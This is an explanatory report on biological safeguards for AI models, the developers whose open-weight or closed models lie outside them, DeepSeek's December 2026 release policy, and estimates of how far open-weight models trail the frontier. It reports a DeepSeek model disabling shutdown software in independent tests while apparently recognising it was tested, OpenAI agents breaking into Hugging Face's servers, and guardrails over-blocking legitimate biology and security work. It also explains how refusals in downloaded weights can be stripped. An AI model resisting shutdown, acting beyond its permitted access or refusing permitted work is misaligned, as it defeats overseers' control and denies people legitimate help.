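# Open-weight and second-tier AI developers outside voluntary biological safeguards

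## What biological safeguards cover and which models lack them

Biological safeguards are the measures that AI developers take to stop their models from helping someone make or spread a biological weapon. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can explain laboratory techniques. The same explanation may help a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and developers try to help only the researcher. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, meaning companies whose models are among the most capable at the time. Each applies safeguards under a policy that it wrote for itself and that does not bind other companies.

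These policies don't cover many capable models. Some are open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Others stay on the servers of firms that have published little about biological risk. Many come from second-tier developers, whose models trail the most capable ones by months rather than years. "Second-tier" refers only to the capability of a developer's models, not to how careful the developer is.

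### How the safeguards work

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, divides technical safeguards into model-level measures, which change the weights, and system-level measures, which act on the service around them. System-level measures are also called service-layer safeguards because they run on the developer's servers. Someone who downloads a model gets the weights but not the service, so system-level safeguards don't cover the downloaded copy.

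Refusal training adjusts a model's weights so that it usually declines dangerous requests. The developer shows the model such requests paired with refusals, or rewards refusals during training, but the model keeps the underlying knowledge. Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Some, but not all, members of the Frontier Model Forum mention data filtering in their policies. Filtering is difficult because knowledge about pathogens also supports vaccine work, and because a model may piece together a dangerous capability from harmless material.

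Filters run on the developer's service, where a second model, called a classifier, reads the user's request and the main model's reply and estimates whether either contains hazardous content. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent (July 2025) describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model that then judges whether the user should see the reply. When the filters on Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, block a biology request, an older model, Opus 5, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

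Filters also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because too many of them affected legitimate users, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In early testing that November, Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. These percentages do not show how many dangerous requests got through before or after the changes, so the claim of equal robustness rests on Anthropic's own testing.

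Filters check one exchange at a time, so they can miss a long project whose individual exchanges look innocuous. Developers therefore also monitor accounts over weeks or months and ban those that show a pattern of misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

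Vetted access is meant for researchers whom the filters would otherwise block. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version, through a Life Sciences Verification Program. The only difference between a blocked user's access and a trusted user's is therefore a setting on Anthropic's servers.

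Service-layer safeguards work only if the weights stay secure, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without those safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to strengthen weight security. By then, the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

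The leading companies' safeguards also have gaps. Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms contractors use to rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites Anthropic's risk report, which says that roughly 50,000 people had this access and that outside vendors, many without adequate screening, had vetted them. Anthropic found and published the lapse itself. Comparisons between "protected" and "unprotected" models should therefore not assume that the protected models are fully covered.

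### How a safety framework triggers them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which safeguards are required at each level of dangerous capability. The developer tests a new model to find which level it reaches, then applies the safeguards for that level.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a *novel* weapon.

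Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology design tasks, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for notable ability. On a virology test that includes images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed CB-1, but treated it as having done so. This classification brings real-time classifiers, controls on who may bypass them, a bounty for people who report weaknesses, rapid-response options and security against theft of the weights.

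Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion on CB-2, judging that weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch kept the model below the threshold. Biologists who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which stands for saving an expert meaningful time. Anthropic still restricted access to dual-use research biology, which went beyond what CB-1 required. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports the same two judgements.

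Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November release, agreed that the newest model had not crossed CB-2, the upper threshold, but complained that outsiders could not tell what result would have counted as crossing it. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company policies, records that an earlier version of the threshold covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the current one covers models that can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but on its face the new wording sets a higher bar, and Anthropic is free to change the threshold because it writes the threshold itself.

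OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025. A model is "High" in biology if it meaningfully helps novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. The next level, "Critical", includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI first applied the High level on 17 July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice in this way. Its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, kept the same classification for biology. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly uses "critical capability levels"; the February 2025 version includes one for significantly helping a poorly resourced actor cause mass casualties.

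Anthropic and OpenAI both turned the safeguards on before they had proof that a model was dangerous, because they could no longer rule it out. If the leading models of 2025 might already have been able to help a novice, a model that matches them a year later might be able to as well, whether or not its developer has a framework for assessing the risk.

### What happens when the weights leave the building

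| Safeguard | Where it operates | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Stays, but further training can weaken or erase it |
| Data filtering | In the weights, as knowledge the model never acquired | Stays, but new training or supplied documents can bring the knowledge back |
| Input and output filters | On the developer's servers | Vanish, unless whoever runs the copy installs new ones |
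| Monitoring and bans | On the developer's servers | Vanish: the developer sees no traffic and has no account to close |
| Vetted access | In the developer's account system | Vanishes: everyone gets the same model |
| Protection of the weights | In the developer's data centres | Loses its purpose |

The safeguards in the upper two rows depend on tamper resistance, which is how well a protection inside the weights survives when someone later modifies the model. Refusal training has little tamper resistance. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a blog explainer for policy readers, describes it as a thin behavioural layer that skilled users can remove with moderate effort, exposing knowledge that remains in the model. Data filtering leaves less of that knowledge in the model, so researchers have tested it as an alternative.

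The lower rows have one exception: many people use open-weight models through a cloud company, which can filter and monitor use as a closed developer does. The protection then depends on the host's choices, and a user who dislikes them can switch hosts or run the model on a private machine. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that once the weights are open the safeguards are "effectively meaningless". That is fair for determined users but too strong for casual ones, who will often encounter whatever refusals the developer trained into the model.

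Freedom to modify models has legitimate uses, including defensive ones. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, the guardrails on leading closed models blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation because they misclassified the work as an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that July urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. The letter's argument, as CBS News reports it, draws on cybersecurity, where a defender can find and repair a flaw with the same tool an attacker would use to exploit it. In biology, repair is slower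 because a vaccine or treatment takes far longer to produce than a software patch.

A developer cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. It can delete the files from its own page, but copies on other people's machines keep working, and a safer version published later replaces only the copies whose owners choose to replace them. Such models "spread irreversibly", according to a survey by Casper and colleagues quoted in *The Open-Weight Problem*. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic loosened the biology filters on a model already in use, and it could tighten them again. An open-weight developer has to choose its safeguards once, with the evidence available on the day of release, and cannot update copies already downloaded if testers later learn more about the model's abilities.

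### Four groups that people run together

Models outside the leading companies' safeguards differ in whether their weights are public and whether their developers have a safety framework, though public debate often treats "open-weight", "Chinese" and "unsafe" as one category. Biological models are a separate case.

The clearest candidate for an open-weight model without a safety framework is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot says the model trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI but reaches frontier-level performance in some categories. Moonshot had no publicly known safety framework by the end of 2025. A later CBS News story about the model doesn't mention one either, though that is weak evidence. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) profiles four Chinese families of open-weight models and describes a wide range of firms behind them, including Baidu, which kept its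 models closed before it began releasing the weights of some flagships.

**Open-weight models with a framework.** OpenAI develops both closed and open-weight models. It released the gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025, under the same Preparedness Framework that governs ChatGPT. Because the downloaded weights would come without filters, OpenAI first trained a version for misuse in-house and judged that even this version fell below the framework's High capability threshold in biology. For an open release, OpenAI applies the framework before publication to decide whether to release the model at all. Afterward, it can no more monitor someone running a downloaded copy of gpt-oss than someone running a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.

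**Closed models from firms with a thin or missing framework.** These developers control their servers and could run every safeguard in the table, but outsiders have trouble telling whether they do. xAI is the usual example. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a published account of its safety tests, and issued a model card and the finished version of its framework only the following month. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large frontier developers to publish a framework, so the main question for an American company of that size is now what its framework commits it to. This is the easiest of the four gaps to close, because a firm that hasn't released its weights can add safeguards to a model already in use.

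**Specialised biological models** learn from biological data such as genetic sequences, and produce predictions or designs instead of conversation. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released one such model, Evo 2, with open weights in February 2025. Evo 2 learned from the genomes of organisms across the tree of life, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The Frontier Model Forum says this kind of data filtering is increasingly common for biological models, but that refusal training and output monitoring for them exist only in theory, partly because dangerous outputs are hard to specify. A chatbot refuses requests written in plain language, whereas a sequence model receives and returns strings of letters that don't state the user's purpose.

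### The novice and the expert

The two levels in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks correspond to two threats. One is that a model helps a novice with some scientific schooling become competent enough to produce a known weapon. The other is that it helps a person or team with real expertise do something that would otherwise have needed one of a handful of specialists. Both concern uplift, how much using the model increases a person's chance of completing a task.

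Missing safeguards matter for novices because there are so many potential novices. Refusals and filters can stop people who lack the skill or patience to get around them, which is much of their purpose. Safeguards on an open-weight model are less of an obstacle, and a novice doesn't have to remove them personally because others can publish altered copies. The work itself is still difficult. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while those who did not carried the errors forward. A novice using a somewhat weaker open-weight model would have the same problem, and the model would probably make more errors.

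Experts are few, and they can catch a model's errors, adapt an open-weight model to a narrow field, or combine it with specialised biological tools. Vetted access is a weaker barrier against them because a malicious expert may hold the credentials that vetting requires. But experts gain least from a model that repeats what they already know, so the full threat depends on abilities at or beyond the frontier. If Anthropic is right that even Mythos 5.1 cannot replace a world-leading specialist, an open-weight model that trails it presumably cannot either.

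AI models may give experts more limited help sooner, and the frameworks are less able to detect it. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, in June 2026, it judged that the model gave limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop biological weapons, and said it was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise. An open-weight developer could release a similar model in good faith after testing only how much it helps novices.

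The two threats are also hard to separate. In an exercise on Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are too few to settle much, and the task was defensive, but Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. No novice or world-leading specialist took part. People in between, with solid training in a neighbouring field, far outnumber the specialists whom CB-2 describes.

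## What developers have promised in writing

Developers make promises about dangerous capabilities in their own safety frameworks and in joint pledges. Pledges usually cover general practices, such as testing a model before release. Many companies outside the leading group have signed a pledge, but fewer have published a framework, and fewer still have explained what level of biological capability would stop them from releasing a model's weights.

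### The Seoul and Chinese pledges

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to assess their models for severe risks, set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep a risk below its threshold.

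The original signatories included Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai). Nvidia, a chipmaker that also releases open-weight models, joined later, along with the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent did not sign.

The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with published frameworks, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments. Eight other signatories, including Mistral and all three Chinese companies, were missing from the list ten months after the deadline for publishing. A company that publishes a framework on time may still promise little about biology, because the commitments let each signatory set its own thresholds.

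In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the AI Safety Commitments from the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about safety, and carry out red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found considerable overlap between these commitments and the Seoul text. But the Chinese text does not require companies to set thresholds or publish a framework, so DeepSeek could keep its promise without explaining when it would withhold a model's weights.

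### DeepSeek's disclosures before its policy

DeepSeek is a useful test of these promises because it has long released its models openly and, until December 2026, had published little about their dangers. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, a disclosure document on its website, the company wrote that it releases "all model weights" under a permissive licence and carries out safety assessments and red teaming. It gave no results and did not mention biological weapons. The misuse risks it listed were privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination.

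The same document describes filters that remove hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement from the training data. A scientific paper about a dangerous pathogen would normally pass all of them, so the filters are no reason to think that DeepSeek's models lack hazardous biological knowledge.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models examined DeepSeek's disclosures in December 2025, and its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero for explaining how it acquires training data. DeepSeek had written that the base version of its V3 model was trained only on web pages and e-books, and that the company also licenses data from other companies. These statements are too general to show whether anyone removed research on pathogens from the training data.

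The same month, DeepSeek released its V3.2 model without publishing safety tests. Its September 2025 paper in *Nature* on an earlier model, R1, had included results on several safety benchmarks and rated the model's own safety as moderate. The results improved when DeepSeek added the risk controls that run on its service, but people who download R1 do not receive those controls.

DeepSeek may also have run tests that it never published. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post cited unnamed sources who said that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet. The scope and timing of the evaluation are not public. DIGITIMES also reported that experts say Chinese firms keep such information confidential because Beijing is alert to AI risks and the firms don't want to damage market confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs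 the non-profit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, said that American companies, by contrast, publish risk reports partly to help raise money. If this explanation is right, the lack of published results is weak evidence that DeepSeek ignored the risk, though outsiders still have no results to check.

Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests, but it disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of the tests that warned of an imminent shutdown. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

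These evaluations tested whether the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people, not whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Fangcun tested the model through DeepSeek's public service, and a downloaded copy could behave differently.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its internal systemic-risk policy in the transparency centre on its website. The document had disappeared by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) that describes the policy from copies saved by social media users. Guancha gives no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek withdrew the policy or only took down the page. Several other outlets had described the document by then, and their accounts agree on its main points.

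The summary opens with DeepSeek's argument that open weights speed up research, let outsiders examine how a model behaves, let users keep their data on their own machines and reduce dependence on a single provider. DeepSeek also accepts that a developer loses much of its control after release, and its policy includes several steps intended to manage that loss.

**Risk areas.** DeepSeek assesses each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For chemical and biological risks, it asks whether the model makes it easier to design, develop, obtain, release, spread or use a weapon. The policy would therefore cover a model that helped someone obtain materials, even if it didn't help with the design.

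**Release channels.** DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Before it releases weights, it must test the model with the service-layer safeguards switched off. A model might therefore be too risky to release as a download even if it is acceptable as a service.

*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), published in the Beijing News, reports that the assessors ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available on that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The question about inclination matters a great deal for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. In biology, the harmful intention normally comes from the user, so the equivalent question is whether the model refuses to help. Someone who downloads the weights can weaken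 those refusals, so the model's ability is the more reliable guide to the risk.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, and with the world's leading models that users can reach only through a controlled service. It sets a separate level for each risk area, so a model could be at L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for biology. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), a model's overall benchmark ranking does not determine its level.

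| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessments |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | DeepSeek analyses the model against its red lines, applies strict mitigations and gets the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | The L2 conditions apply, and an internal record must show a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

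At L2, DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. This could delay wide access while testers look for problems, but only until the weights become public. L2 may well matter most in practice, because a second-tier developer by definition trails the frontier and so will reach L3 less often.

**Red lines.** A red line marks the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. DeepSeek takes its red lines from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four risk areas have five types of red line between them. Each takes into account where people will use the model, who might cause the harm and what the model would enable them to do. L1 models are exempt from this analysis.

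DeepSeek has set up an AI ethics committee that must approve the release of weights at L2 or above. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. The committee also reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents.

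If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek also plans to repeat its assessments during training, at deployment and before major updates. If it finds a problem later, it can change the training data, the training method or its detection systems.

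### What the policy leaves open

DeepSeek used to describe releasing all its weights as a settled practice, but in its policy it now names circumstances in which it would keep them private. After the summary appeared, some developers worried that DeepSeek was preparing to abandon open weights. Guancha (观察者网) disagreed, pointing out that the company restates its commitment to them in the opening lines.

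None of the press accounts gives a numerical threshold for biology, names the biological tests or lists the reference models. This makes the levels hard for outsiders to apply, because a model can rank above a rival on one biology test and below it on another. Anthropic also relies on a good deal of judgement in its system cards, but it at least reports scores on named tests and some of the thresholds it compares them with.

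DeepSeek's levels also depend on what other companies have released. A DeepSeek model can fall from L2 to L1 because a competitor releases a stronger one. DeepSeek could then publish the weights without a red-line analysis, even if the model's biological ability had not changed. OpenAI and Anthropic instead define their thresholds by what a model would help someone do.

For its test without safeguards, DeepSeek switches off the protections on its servers, but none of the accounts mentions retraining the model to stop it refusing, which OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. If DeepSeek tests only the original weights, a model that refuses most dangerous requests could look safer than it would be after someone modified it.

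The safety margin at L3 is the strictest condition in the policy and the hardest to verify. DeepSeek decides how large a margin is sufficient, records its reasoning internally, and submits the decision to a committee of its own staff. Outside experts attend only by invitation. Anthropic and OpenAI also make their own release decisions, so this arrangement doesn't make the process a sham. But an outsider could not tell a careful L3 approval from a careless one until the weights were public, when DeepSeek could no longer reverse the decision.

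Chinese reporters have raised similar doubts. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the Yicai journalist 刘 (2026) wrote that it remains to be seen whether companies will strictly enforce their own promises, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests. 观察者网 asked how DeepSeek will rate its next important model and how much of the assessment it will publish. A published rating for that model, along with the biological tests behind it, would be much better evidence than the policy alone.

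### How other developers compare

Other Chinese developers have taken more visible steps on cyberattacks than on biology. Alibaba and Tencent both announced in late 2026 that they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to limit the risks of releasing weights, 观察者网 reported. Moonshot filtered cyber-related data when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3. This shows that an open-weight developer is willing to filter data against at least one kind of misuse. But filtering out cyber material does not remove information about pathogens, so biology would need its own filter.

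Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes testing the model's responses to harmful requests, including ones about chemical and biological weapons. This kind of test measures whether the model refuses, but not how much it could help if it complied.

Under the American company xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025, the model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests about biological and chemical weapons. xAI can easily measure this rate on a service it controls. The limit is less useful for an open-weight model, because the refusals and filters that keep the rate down may no longer work once someone downloads the model.

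Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from threat scenarios, such as a person with little skill producing a known weapon. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of these scenarios, Meta classes it as high risk and withholds it until mitigations reduce the risk. If the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, Meta classes it as critical and stops development. The word "uniquely" makes the critical threshold depend partly on what other tools can already do.

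Nvidia's framework, also from 2025, scores a model's risks, including chemical and biological hazards. Nvidia promises to restrict access to the weights at first if a model shows frontier capabilities, but the framework does not specify a level of biological ability that would rule out a release.

The table compares the eight companies with DeepSeek. Undated entries describe the position at the end of 2025, so a company may have published more since.

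| Developer | Safety framework | Biological threshold | Published biological tests | Rule for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Summary published in December 2026, off its website a day later | Comparison with other models, plus red lines | None known with the policy | Committee approval from L2; documented safety margin at L3 |
| Moonshot | None known | None known | Responses to harmful requests, for Kimi K2 | None known; cyber data filtered for Kimi K3.1 Pro |
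| Alibaba | None known | None known | None known | Late 2026 promise to reduce cyberattack ability |
| Tencent | None known | None known | None known | Late 2026 promise to reduce cyberattack ability |
| Z.ai | Promised in Seoul, but not on METR's list | None known | None known | None known |
| Mistral | Promised in Seoul, but not on METR's list | None known | None known | None known |
| xAI | August 2025 | Fewer than one in 20 restricted requests answered | Yes, for Grok 4 | None known beyond the general limit |
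| Meta | February 2025 | Significant help with a defined threat scenario | Yes, for Llama 3 | No release at high risk |
| Nvidia | 2025 | Risk score with no fixed biological level | None known | Restricted access at first for frontier capabilities |

Mistral's entries in the table look much like Z.ai's, and DeepSeek's rule for open weights is more detailed than Nvidia's, so the table does not divide neatly by country. It also does not rank the models by danger. A weak model from a company with no framework may pose less risk than a strong model from a company with a long framework.

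### Clauses that depend on rivals' conduct

Frontier developers have also reserved the right to respond to competitors that lack comparable safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area of capability if another frontier developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without similar protections. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

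To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has occurred, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

In biology, an open-weight model with High capability could trigger this clause. OpenAI could then easily meet the requirement to remain more protective, because almost any filter on its servers would protect more than a downloaded model with no filter. The main constraint would be the requirement not to add meaningfully to the risk, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that requirement.

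Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a looser version of the same idea, without OpenAI's list of conditions. It recommends its mitigations for the whole industry and says that Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's earlier policies contained a clause similar to OpenAI's. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its model would add little to the existing risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

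In the February 2026 version, Anthropic separated the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry, and dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A rival that catches up can therefore remove Anthropic's obligation to pause, even if that rival has no safeguards.

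Anthropic kept its biological safeguards after this change. In September 2026, under the new policy, it treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1 and applied the corresponding protections. The clause about competitors concerns whether Anthropic must halt development, not whether it filters biological requests on its service.

OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, as 刘 reported, and Anthropic recently delayed training its next model. Both did so despite competitive pressure, which shows some willingness to accept delay. It is weaker evidence that they would keep their biology filters, which drive away legitimate customers every day and would be harder to justify commercially if a free model offered the same help without them.

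## Tests of biological ability and refusals in released models

A free model can replace a filtered one only if it is about as capable and will answer the same questions. Safety frameworks cannot show whether a model meets these conditions, but outsiders can test it once it is public. Government bodies, non-profits and individual researchers have measured how far open-weight models trail the leading models in general ability and cyberattack skills. On biology, they have published much more about how often models refuse than about what the models can do.

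### The lag in general ability

The capability lag is the time between a leading closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. The best-known estimates, from the research institute Epoch AI, put the average lag at about three months up to October 2025 and about four months since January 2026. *Open Source AI Closes the Gap* (2026), a blog post by Intelligibberish, repeats the three-month figure. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, gives the same four-month figure. The one-month difference is too small to show that the lag is growing.

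Epoch derives the lag from its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one number per model. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because new models solve nearly all of an old one and old models solve almost none of a new one. Epoch therefore uses a statistical model to estimate benchmark difficulty and AI model ability together, with AI models tested on several benchmarks linking the old ones to the new. It then compares the dates when closed and open-weight models first reached the same score. If a closed model first reached a score in January and the first open-weight model to match it came out in April, the lag at that score is three months.

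The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a similar method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance p of solving the task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted an equation to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. In the equation, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91% of the time.

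Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That lag of about six months is longer than Epoch's average. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, puts the lag at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on external data.

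The estimates differ partly because the testers use different benchmarks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, and Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 92.9%. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview.

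Models may have seen public test questions during training, but they are much less likely to have seen private ones. The leading models also score so close to full marks on GPQA Diamond that it can hardly separate them. An index built mainly from older public benchmarks will therefore tend to show a shorter lag than one built from hard private tests. For example, Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that the models could not have seen.

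### The lag in cyberattacks

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag in cyberattack ability in more detail. Researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty from technical non-expert to expert. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by five months.

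UK AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where a model must plan and carry out an entire attack. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. UK AISI therefore estimates the lag in cyber ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

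In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark interprets the wider gap on long attacks as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores on short tasks suggest. UK AISI is more cautious about its result, since it used only a few simulated networks and a model that stalls may lack either a particular cyber skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. If Clark is right, the same problem could affect biology, where most tests consist of short questions but a real project would take months.

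When UK AISI published these figures, it did not know whether open-weight models would also match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. At least one, GLM-5.2's successor GLM-5.3, appears to have come close. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, a concern about cyberattacks rather than biology.

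*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also cite an assessment by CAISI, which is not a competitor and ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Open-weight models don't catch up at the same rate on every task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American assessment in July 2026 but remained far behind the leading American models on the hardest attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

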